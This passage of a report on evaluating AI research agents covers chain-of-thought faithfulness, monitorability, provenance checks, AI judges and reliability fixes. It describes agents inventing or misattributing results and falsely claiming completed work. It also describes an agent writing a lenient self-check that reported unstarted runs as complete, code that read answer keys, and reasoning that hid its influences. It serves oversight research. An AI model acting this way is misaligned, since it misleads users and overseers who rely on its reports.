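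The check was somewhat lenient, because the team had used the same 50 traces to refine the categories. The team is also less confident in labels that require judging the agent's thinking, including the label for the most common fault, the uncorrected flaw. A rate for human projects would help in interpreting the 83%, since human papers also list limitations that their authors never fixed. The 83% suggests that the problem is common in these agents, but it is not a precise rate.

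Newer models did invent results less often. The judge found invented results in three of 100 traces each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Leaving a known flaw uncorrected was among the ten most common faults for seven of the eight systems.

Zhang and Li found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it in even newer models. When they removed the evidence for an answer, their Claude agents stated in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84% of those runs, the agent gave the original answer anyway. Adding "insufficient data" to the multiple-choice options more than halved the credit for unsupported answers. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, gave correct answers that followed the evidence in only 35% of runs, compared with 56% for the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

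### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

All of these labels depend partly on what the agent wrote about its own thinking. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and consider it faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual chains of thought, counts flawed reasoning as faithful if the model really used it to reach the answer. It counts even a tidy justification as unfaithful if the model had already chosen the answer.

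*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three requirements. The text should be sufficient, meaning that it determines the answer; complete, meaning that nothing in the request affected the answer without appearing in the text; and necessary, meaning that changing the text would change the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is complete by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the model never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

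If a trace doesn't mention an influence, that is therefore only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose a user's stated belief influences half of an agent's runs, and the agent mentions the belief in 20% of those runs and in none of the others. Finding no mention of the belief in a trace then lowers the probability that it influenced the run only from 50% to 44%.

To test whether the reasoning was necessary for the answer, researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews such work and describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one study it covers, reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but that study used only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions.

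Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. On easier problems, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy for a long calculation than for a question the model could answer from memory.

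More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Research differs from competition maths, but a model that can do this could also weigh two hypotheses without writing either down.

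*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that followed a plan and spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The agent could still move from one hypothesis to the next, but a reader would struggle to tell which result had prompted the change. The paper proposes a protocol that requires the agent to record each hypothesis, state how strongly it believes it, and link every change of belief to specific evidence. Testers then no longer have to guess whether an update happened. However, the agent writes this record itself, so the beliefs it states could still differ from those that guided its work.

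### When a trace can convict or acquit

The commands and outputs in a trace record what happened, so they can show that an agent reached its answer improperly even if its written reasoning is unreliable. In AutoResearchEval, one task was to learn to solve equations from training data. For one equation, the agent found the exact solution in the instructions and submitted that formula without reading the data. The prediction was almost perfect, but the commands alone showed that the agent had learned nothing from the data.

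An agent's own words can also be evidence against it, as when it calls its main finding uninterpretable and publishes it anyway. Whatever the reason for that decision, the agent produced a warning and disregarded it in the report. A missing statement is much weaker evidence. If the agent with the patient records never mentions dose, the tester can say that it failed to document a check, but not that it never considered one. If the commands show that it never opened the dose table, the tester can say that it didn't check the doses.

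A trace can disprove a specific suspicion about what an agent did. If someone suspects that the agent never compared patients on the same dose, a command that made the comparison and a matching output show that it did. But they can't show that the comparison influenced the conclusion, however convincing the agent's written reasoning is.

AI judges can also make this mistake. Zhang and Li gave judges the answer key and condensed traces from runs in which the evidence had been reversed. In almost nine out of ten comparisons, the judges scored a run that ignored the reversed evidence above one that followed it, because they were grading against the original answer. When instructed to grade whether the answer followed from the data, they preferred the run that followed the reversed evidence in more than seven out of ten comparisons.

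The tester has to change a result to find out whether it mattered. In the invented trace, the tester could replay the first five steps, change the patient records so that both age groups received the same dose, and let the agent continue from step 6. Several runs of each version would separate the effect of the doses from ordinary variation between runs. If the agent blames slow kidneys equally often in both versions, the dose table had little influence on its conclusion, even if the agent discusses the table at length in the trace.

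## Checking the report against the experiment's records

Most people who use an agent's results read only its report. Suppose the agent with the patient records reports that its formula is right for 73.6% of patients at the second hospital. A reader can't tell whether that figure came from the experiment the agent describes, from a different experiment or from no experiment at all. Provenance is the link from a reported number to the run and file that produced it. A tester can establish provenance only if those files still exist.

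### What to keep from every run

*Paper Pilot* (2026), a design for a system that helps write scientific papers, lists the records that should support each reported number: the code version, a hash of the data, the random seed, the software environment, the logs and the outputs. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same data without reading it line by line.

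The agent should also keep its crashed runs, rejected models and abandoned ideas, because a reader who sees only the final run can't tell how many attempts came before it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a set of separate folders for the claims, code, results and research history. Tags distinguish what a person supplied, what a model proposed and what the computer ran. Each claim's entry gives the conditions under which the claim should hold and a result that would disprove it.

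Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose a log that the agent can add to but never rewrite. If the agent drops a result or revises a claim, the original stays in the log. When a laboratory has to hide confidential data, the log still shows that the data exist, so a reader can tell private evidence from missing evidence. A claim to have made a new material would link to the sample, the instrument file, the reference database and the rule for deciding what counts as new. In a dispute like the one over A-Lab, those links would help locate the error. Yin and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

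### Tracing one number

Suppose the agent's full sentence is "Averaged over five random seeds, the formula is right for 73.6% of patients at the second hospital." The tester first writes down that 73.6 is supposed to be the final formula's accuracy on the second hospital's patients, averaged over five seeds. The tester then searches the results files for 73.6 and finds it.

| Seed | Accuracy, first hospital (%) | Accuracy, second hospital (%) |
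|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4 | 70.1 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 68.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 73.6 |
| 4 | 85.3 | 69.2 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 70.7 |
| Average | 85.0 | 70.4 |

The number is an accuracy from the right hospital, but it belongs to seed 3 alone, the best of the five. The average is 70.4%. If the agent had written 85.0%, the tester would have found that number too, under the first hospital. The tester can catch both mistakes by comparing each part of the description with the file, but not by searching for the value alone.

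The tester should then recompute the average from the stored predictions, in case the summary file is wrong. The code version used for these runs also has to match the method in the report. If the agent changed its formula after the runs, even the 70.4% result comes from the old formula.

Yin and colleagues want the agent to store a link to the source of a sentence when it writes the sentence. In one of their examples, an agent writes 87.4 in a draft, but the linked results file contains 84.7. A program can then compare every number in a report with its source, so a person needs to look only at the mismatches.

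### Into the Unknown: 15 open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of check to whole research projects. For this benchmark, released in October, ten scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what each follow-up would have to achieve to succeed. Nearly all the papers came from US Department of Energy laboratories. The 15 problems cover quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and several other fields, and an agent can pursue all of them by computation alone. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

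Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's proposal, and every condition that the grader would check. It had internet access and no time limit, and if it stopped early the team restarted it, for up to five rounds. It had to submit a paper, its code and its logs. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then graded the submission on three conditions:

- Integrity: the submission contains no invented or unverifiable claims. For example, numbers in the paper must trace to the logs, and the method must match the code.
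- Completeness: the submission includes everything the task required, such as a timestamped plan that the agent wrote before its evaluation runs.
- Sufficiency: the work reaches the standard that the scientist set.

Each condition consists of specific questions, which Claude Opus 5 drafted and the scientists edited. A submission meets a condition only if it passes every question. The judge graded each submission four times, and the submission had to pass a question in at least three of the four gradings for it to count as passed.

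Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, which gave 135 submissions. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check. Only one submission was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard, so none met all three conditions.

| Agent | Submissions that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
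| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

Requiring a pass on every question is strict. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the grades and counted 2,376 integrity questions, or about 18 per submission. An agent with an independent 98% chance of passing each of 18 questions would pass them all in only about 70% of its submissions. But lowering the requirement to 90% of the questions helps only three agents. GPT-6 Astra rises to 13 of 15 submissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rise to 9, while the other six agents stay at zero.

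The most common integrity faults were mismatches between the paper and the code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Some were fairly small, such as reporting ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Only two submissions contained results that the agent had typed into its code and presented as computed.

An agent's own checks can fail to catch such faults. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but it scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked whether its experiments were finished by using the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read 64 traces closely and found lenient self-checking in 58 of them.

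The zero for sufficiency is harder to interpret. No human researchers attempted the problems under the same rules, and some of the scientific targets, which 83 submissions missed, may be impossible for anyone to meet. The integrity result doesn't have this weakness, because an agent that fails to solve a problem can still report honestly what it did.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An unsupported number may be invented, or it may be a real result that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. They excluded 45 that were settings or other non-results. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the right source, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 had no source in the files. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported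 numbers were real but misattributed.

| What the agent reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method | A run of the baseline method |
| An average error over three seeds | One of the seeds |
| An error of 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | A log line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |

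The files can't show why an agent made these mistakes. An agent that reports the baseline's score as its own misleads the reader as badly as one that invents a score. The four-in-five figure also covers only numbers, so it leaves out false claims to have run an experiment.

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. This check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because a long run produces so many values that almost any number will match one of them. If the files hold 2,000 values scattered evenly between 0 and 1, an invented three-digit decimal has an 86% chance of matching at least one. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched a value in the files.

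Their stricter checker also uses the words around the number, such as the rest of the sentence or the row and column labels in a table. It finds every stored value that rounds to the reported number, then scores how many words the value's label and file name share with that context. It repeats the search for ten nearby numbers. The checker certifies the reported number only if its score reaches a fixed threshold and is higher than the scores of all ten nearby numbers.

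For example, one agent reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749. The checker certified it because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another agent reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 stored values, but the checker rejected it because the best match was a setting.

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, Alfaqeeh and colleagues judged 78 to be correctly sourced (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). The checker certified only about a quarter of the reported results. It can also certify a number from the wrong source when that source has nearly the same label as the right one. For example, the label for seed 3's accuracy shares most of its words with a sentence about the average over five seeds, so a checker of this kind might certify 73.6% as the average. Recomputing the average would catch the error.

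### Why "not verified" doesn't mean "false"

Most of the numbers that the checker did not certify were correctly sourced, an estimated 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. Out of 100 reported results, the checker would certify about 23. If 57% of the remaining 77 are correctly sourced, a tester who rejected them all would discard 44 correctly sourced results to remove 33 unsupported ones.

The checker can fail to certify a correct number for several reasons. When a sentence contains several numbers, some of the words around one number describe the others. In a table of similar results, nearby values may match the context equally well. Sometimes a log line with a vague label scores higher than the right entry. A number that appears nowhere in the files may also be correct, because the agent could have quoted it from an earlier paper or calculated it without saving the result. A person should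 therefore check the uncertified numbers before anyone calls them false.

Certification shows where a number came from, but not whether the experiment was any good. The agent that blamed ageing kidneys had correctly reported a 3 mmHg difference between age groups, and that number would trace to its source.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human checkers had seen. It accepted about 95% of the correctly sourced numbers, compared with 49% for the automatic checker. But it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the automatic checker accepted 7. Among the numbers that the team had not used to tune any method, 52 were accepted by both, and 51 of those were right. A tester could rely on the numbers that both accept and send the rest to a person.

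### How far to trust an AI judge

Into the Unknown used GPT-6 Astra, the contestant with the best results, as its judge. Language models sometimes favour their own output, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, another contestant, regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and questions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

| Developer of the agent | Integrity questions failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity questions failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
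|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The Claude judge also gave OpenAI's agents the best grades, so favouritism probably doesn't explain all of their lead. The Claude judge was more lenient towards every group, especially Anthropic's agents, but with so few submissions, that difference between groups could be due to chance.

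The doubled pass rate depends on only a few cases. The judges disagreed about eight submissions, and the Claude judge was more lenient on seven. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The difference is clearer across individual questions (p = 0.014). Nobody has established which judge was right, so the 21 passes out of 135 are one judge's result, and another judge could have passed many more.

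A judge may also check too few numbers. As the judge, GPT-6 Astra answered only about 2.4 questions per submission on whether numbers could be traced. Claude Opus 5.5's submissions did well on these questions, but the automatic checker certified 14% of their numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions and 76% for GPT-6 Astra's own. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reports its headline numbers correctly and the others less carefully, but they would need to trace more of its numbers by hand to be sure.

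Lee and colleagues tested each judge's consistency by having both grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 87% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 58%. The overall grade can change when a judge changes just one of its answers.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so the team compared the grades with the opinions of the scientists who had set the problems. Each scientist read three AI-written papers without knowing which agent had written them. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had achieved the goal, and the grades agreed with all 41. Agreement was about 80% for other major weaknesses and about two-thirds for scientific quality. These results show that the judge usually notices the faults an expert would raise, but they don't show how often it fails sound work. Another limitation is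 that the scientists assessed papers, while the integrity grades depend on code and logs.

### What reviewers miss without the files

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an experiment's logs and code help a reviewer. They had an AI auditor look for faults such as choosing results by their test scores. The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

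In one experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately made 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset wrong, which limits an honest method to a score of about 80% or 70%. Three runs of The AI Scientist v2 scored 100%. The code showed that the system had often tested its method on a small part of the data, or on new data it had made, and its papers didn't always mention this.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with newer agents. Their system, ResearchArena, had three agents write 117 computer-science papers. One AI reviewer scored each paper from the text alone. Other AI reviewers also saw the code and logs, and two of the human researchers then compared every paper with its files.

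| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with the code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradicted their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

A reviewer that read only the text rated Claude Code's papers as highly as human submissions (average score 5.42) to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But this reviewer was poor at telling good papers from bad ones, scoring accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones. After checking the files, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

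Different reviewers with different instructions gave the second set of scores, so the fall isn't entirely due to the files. The mismatch rates are firmer evidence, since a number either matches the results file or doesn't. Kimi Code invented some of its results and reported comparisons with methods it had never run. For some agents, misattribution may therefore explain fewer of the unsupported numbers than it did in *Into the Unknown*.

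### A ledger kept by 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents shared a server for their papers and reviewed one another's work. From the start, they also recorded in a ledger which output files their results came from, covering 1.92 million numbers in all. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from those files, and reproduced every one they tested.

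The agents also founded a journal, whose referees at first read only the text. These referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. An objection was therefore little evidence that a draft was flawed.

Running the code gave much better information. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data. The scripts overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The agent that edited the journal also read submitted code, and in three pending submissions it found a program that looked up the answer key, a prompt that gave away the functions the model was supposed to discover, and a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After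 the editor's warning, another agent checked its own work, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. According to Maier, the ratings for rigour came from two Gemini models that read only the text. These ratings are weaker evidence than the recomputed numbers, especially since all 21 text-only AI judges the study tested failed a simple check involving scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories were not significantly different from human ones.

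The ledger couldn't stop agents from misinterpreting correct numbers. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agent treated this as proof that there was no effect. Even if every number in such an abstract traced to the right run, concluding that there was no effect would still require an equivalence margin and a narrow enough confidence interval.

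## What makes an agent more stable

A ledger can reveal a false number after a run, but it doesn't make the next run more reliable. The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the agent with the patient records changes its answer because a statistics package changed between runs, the scientist should keep the package at one version. If the agent gets its arithmetic wrong, a tested program should do the arithmetic. If it reports an analysis that never finished, the scientist needs a check that rejects unfinished work.

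### Fixing the software and the model

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes a system that searches the literature for existing drugs that might treat a disease. After people test the drugs, its agent Finch analyses the results. Finch starts every run in a container, which holds the same packaged software each time, so two runs can't differ because one started with a newer statistics package. Finch can install more software as it works, so a tester should record those additions too. All the Finch runs used the container, so they don't show how much it helped.

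Robin began as an agent that chose which tool to use next. It almost always used the tools in the same order, so the team replaced those choices with a fixed program to make the system more stable. Language models still propose and rank the drugs.

Keeping the base model unchanged is harder. A laboratory can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. With a commercial model, the laboratory can only request a particular version, record which version produced the output, and repeat its tests when the provider withdraws that version.

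### Tested tools in place of new code

An agent that writes a new program for every run can make a new mistake each time. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a robot that dispenses and mixes liquids (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025, *AutoLabs*). Language models write the procedure as a list of steps in a simple format. In the last step, AutoLabs avoids writing a new program by using an ordinary one with fixed rules to convert the list into the long file that the robot reads.

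The team reports that this program converts the steps with perfect accuracy, whereas language models can make mistakes even when they only have to fill in a template. R&D World reports that the files for four of the five test experiments loaded every time, and the fifth had occasional problems. The robot fully carried out two of the five experiments.

The team also gave the agents four calculators, including one that works out the volume of a chemical from its weight. The calculators generally reduced errors in two experiments on making esters, where the task closely matched what one calculator did, but they increased errors in another experiment. Agents sometimes gave a calculator the wrong values or mixed up the units. A tested tool prevents calculation mistakes, but the agent still has to choose the right tool and give it the right inputs.

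*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole research methods. Its agent, which studies how AI models work internally, has a library of 32 analysis methods, each with working code, instructions and a list of common failures. In experiments that alter a model's internal activity, the agent used separate data to choose the strength of the change. Claude Code, a general coding agent, used one fixed strength without testing alternatives.

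### Checks that must pass before a claim is accepted

Agents can also claim to have finished work when there is no evidence that they did. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small computing tasks, such as training a model on images, and prompted it to reflect on and criticise its work. The agent claimed success on all eight, but none had the records to support the claim.

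EviBound adds two checks. Before the work starts, the agent must state which run, files and measurements will prove success, and the system rejects placeholders such as "to be generated". Afterwards, a program looks up the run in an experiment log and confirms that it finished and that the files exist. If the agent specified measurements, the program also checks that their values fall within the stated range. With both checks, seven tasks passed and the system blocked the eighth before it began. The full set of eight took 26 minutes, compared with 24 without the checks.

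With only the second check, two of the eight tasks failed. Chen counts these as false claims, but the check blocked both, so neither would have reached a report. The first check mainly gave the agent a chance to correct its plan. In one of the two tasks, the agent promised eight measurements but its code recorded only five. With both checks, it removed the other three from its promise and passed. A tester should therefore compare what the agent finally promised with what the user requested.

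The first result is also weaker evidence against the agent without checks than it appears, because that agent didn't have to log its work and may have done some of it without leaving a record. Each version attempted each task only once. Chen argues that one run is enough because a record either exists or doesn't, but whether the agent produces the record can vary between runs. Zero false claims in eight tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 37%. Finishing an experiment and saving all its files also doesn't show that the experiment was well designed.

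AutoLabs uses a language model to check the content of a procedure. In one version, the model answers specific questions, such as whether each chemical has its own step, which made the steps more accurate. In the other, a reasoning model rereads the whole procedure up to five times and corrects any mistakes it finds. This reduced errors in the chemical amounts by 37% for the simplest agent and by more than half for the others.

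### Voting among independent runs

Some differences between runs come from reasonable choices that no check would reject. The tester can then run the agent several times and take the majority answer. Suppose five independent runs answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five runs are right:

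10p^3(1 − p)^2 + 5p^4(1 − p) + p^5

| Chance that each run is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Voting makes the agent's usual answer more likely to win, so it helps an agent that is usually right and harms one that is usually wrong. The 84% also assumes that every question is equally hard. If the agent is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, it averages 70%. A majority vote of five also averages 70%, because the gain on the easier questions cancels out the loss on the harder ones.

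When a question has many possible answers, the most common one can be right even if most runs are wrong. If five runs are each right 40% of the time and their wrong answers all differ, the correct answer is the most common one 66% of the time.

Shared errors are a bigger problem. Suppose a flaw in the base model makes every run wrong on the same 20% of yes-or-no questions. On the rest, each run is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so a single run still averages 70% accuracy.

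| Five runs, each right 70% of the time | Independent errors | Some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 84% | 79% |
| All five runs agree | 17% | 61% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 1.4% | 33% |

With shared errors, the runs agree much more often, but a unanimous answer is wrong a third of the time. If every error were shared, five runs would be no more accurate than one. Real agents can share errors too. In the light-detector study, three of five Claude runs with the same prompt gave the same false explanation, so a vote would have chosen it.

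Combining different methods can reduce shared errors. For example, when the AI judge and the word-matching checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested both accepted a number, they were almost always right.

Robin combines several runs of Finch because Finch's results can vary even with the same data and instructions. In one experiment, Robin's team treated retinal cells with a drug and measured which genes became more or less active. Finch analysed the data eight times, and Robin reported the share of analyses that identified each gene, so readers can see which findings depend on a single analysis. More than half of the analyses picked out the same genes. However, all eight used the same six samples, so their agreement doesn't show whether another batch of cells would respond the same way.

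Repeating Finch's analysis may also fail to reveal an error in the size of an effect. In a later experiment, Finch calculated that the drug ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of particles 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Both found an increase, but Finch's figure was about four times as large. The human analyst also subtracted background signal, but the team describes that signal as minimal, so subtracting it probably doesn't explain the gap. Repeated Finch runs could all produce the 7.5-fold figure if they made the same analysis choices.

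### Corrections from a laboratory's operators

Operators often know details about their equipment that no manual contains, and they have to explain them in every session if the agent has no memory. Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, gave agents at Argonne National Laboratory a way to store these details.

When an operator corrects the agent, a background agent decides whether the correction contains a lesson worth keeping. If it does, and the lesson doesn't nearly duplicate an existing one, the system saves it with the problem it solves and an embedding of the text. When a new task arrives, the system searches for saved problems with similar embeddings and gives the agent their lessons.

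Stored corrections were tested on a robot that makes thin polymer films. In the hardest task, the agent had to find the best temperature and coating speed in a paper, then combine basic commands to fetch a substrate, uncap a vial, draw up the solution and spread it. Without corrections, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could complete the simplest task, moving a vial, but every model did much worse on longer tasks. Stored corrections improved every model, and GPT-4o then worked reliably on all three tasks.

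At an X-ray instrument, corrections helped agents write the right command but not find the right particle in an image. Only OpenAI's o3 consistently did well on the hardest image task, but it often invented commands when asked to move a vial with the robot, so the most reliable model depended on the task. The comparisons at the X-ray instrument are rough because each task had four trials, and even four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of 40%.

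Stored advice can also go out of date. Vriza and colleagues point out that instruments drift and need regular calibration, and that operators must teach the agent about new equipment. If a recalibration makes a stored correction wrong, the agent could repeat the mistake in every later run. Laboratories should therefore date their corrections and review them when the equipment changes.

### Training an agent to replicate papers

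In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the model's own judgement. They created Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, the agent must recreate a hidden results figure from a paper by running the experiment, scaled down if necessary. It has an hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor. Papers leave out many details, so the agent has to decide how to fill the gaps.

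The trained agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It directs Codex, a coding agent that runs OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. In training, Faraday attempted each task eight times. An AI judge scored each attempt on points such as whether the experiment tested the paper's claim and whether the agent had cheated. The training then made the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Because the judge's scores also vary, the team averaged three scores for each attempt.

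Before training, Faraday's underlying model, with the same scaffold, was the weakest agent in the comparison, even though it could call GPT-5.5. After training, Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the 68 test tasks, which came from areas of science outside its training. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Revising GPT-5.5's prompt through 24 rounds of feedback barely narrowed the gap.

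Some of Faraday's habits should make its results more reliable. In a task to predict forces on atoms, it repeated the experiment five times at each training-set size and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 run used only one seed. In another task, after training failed, Codex tried to set a network's values by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

These results don't show whether Faraday is more repeatable, because Falck and colleagues average eight runs per task, and that average can rise even if the runs differ as much as before.

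The judge is also more consistent than it is accurate. The team compared the judge's rankings with those of human experts on tasks where it disagreed with a simpler judge. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the judge's agreement was 0.66 with itself and 0.19 with the experts. The experts didn't agree much with one another either (0.30). They preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the team had chosen cases where the judge already strongly favoured Faraday.

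### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Faraday improved while its scaffold stayed the same, which fits the study of 25,000 runs by Krishnan, Jablonka and colleagues. The study's summary attributes 41.4% of the variation in success to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold. Mechanist's results seem to suggest the opposite.

Wang and colleagues gave each system the main claim from each of 16 papers, without the paper or its code, and asked it to design and run an experiment to test the claim. Human experts scored the use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. Mechanist scored between 83% and 92%, about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code. AI judges also put Mechanist first, but by a smaller margin. Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.8. Mechanist used the older Opus 4.7 in the team's case studies, and if it also did so in this test, it beat Claude Code with an older model.

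A research scaffold can also make an agent worse. AI Scientist, an older system designed for research, scored lower than Claude Code because it used much of its fixed budget on problems such as missing software and misplaced files.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. The first divides up the variation among the models and scaffolds that the team chose, so the shares depend on those choices. For example, suppose three models succeed on 30%, 50% and 70% of tasks, and changing the scaffold moves each by 4 points. The scaffold then accounts for 1.5% of the variation. If the models instead succeed on 48%, 50% and 52%, and changing the scaffold moves each by 13 points, the scaffold accounts for 94%.

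The second pattern also occurs in practice. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* summarises BiomniBench-DA, a test of biomedical data analysis in which the leading models using the same scaffold scored within about 5 points of one another. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5.4's score by 13.5 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 and its predecessor differed by 3.8. Mechanist's library and verification step could likewise have a larger effect than the two simple scaffolds did in the study of 25,000 runs.

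AutoLabs provides a more direct comparison because Panapitiya and colleagues varied both the model and the scaffold. They tested 20 configurations on five experiments, ten times each. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini cut errors in the chemical amounts by 75% for a single agent and 83% for a team of agents. GPT-4o often treated a 1% solution of an ingredient as the pure ingredient, while o3-mini interpreted the instruction correctly. Self-checks that reread the whole procedure also helped, but they used a reasoning model, so part of their benefit came from the model.

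None of these comparisons isolates stability. Success rates and quality scores measure how well an agent performs, and Wang and colleagues scored only one attempt per system for each paper. AutoLabs used ten runs, but its main results are averages, which don't show how much the runs varied. To find out whether the model or the scaffold makes an agent more stable, a tester would need to run each combination of the two several times on the same tasks and compare how much the results vary.

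### The cost of consistency

An agent can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Robin uses a language model to compare pairs of proposed drug treatments. When given the same pair again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for human experts. But on average, only 7.25 of its top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. If the experts were right, the model would consistently include two or three weaker proposals in its top ten.

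More capable models can also make the same mistakes repeatedly. In AutoLabs, the agents that used o3-mini throughout often divided the water for a mixture among several steps, despite instructions and checks meant to prevent this. The final amounts could still be correct, but the procedures were longer than necessary. Someone who repeated these runs and looked only for disagreement between them would have missed the problem.

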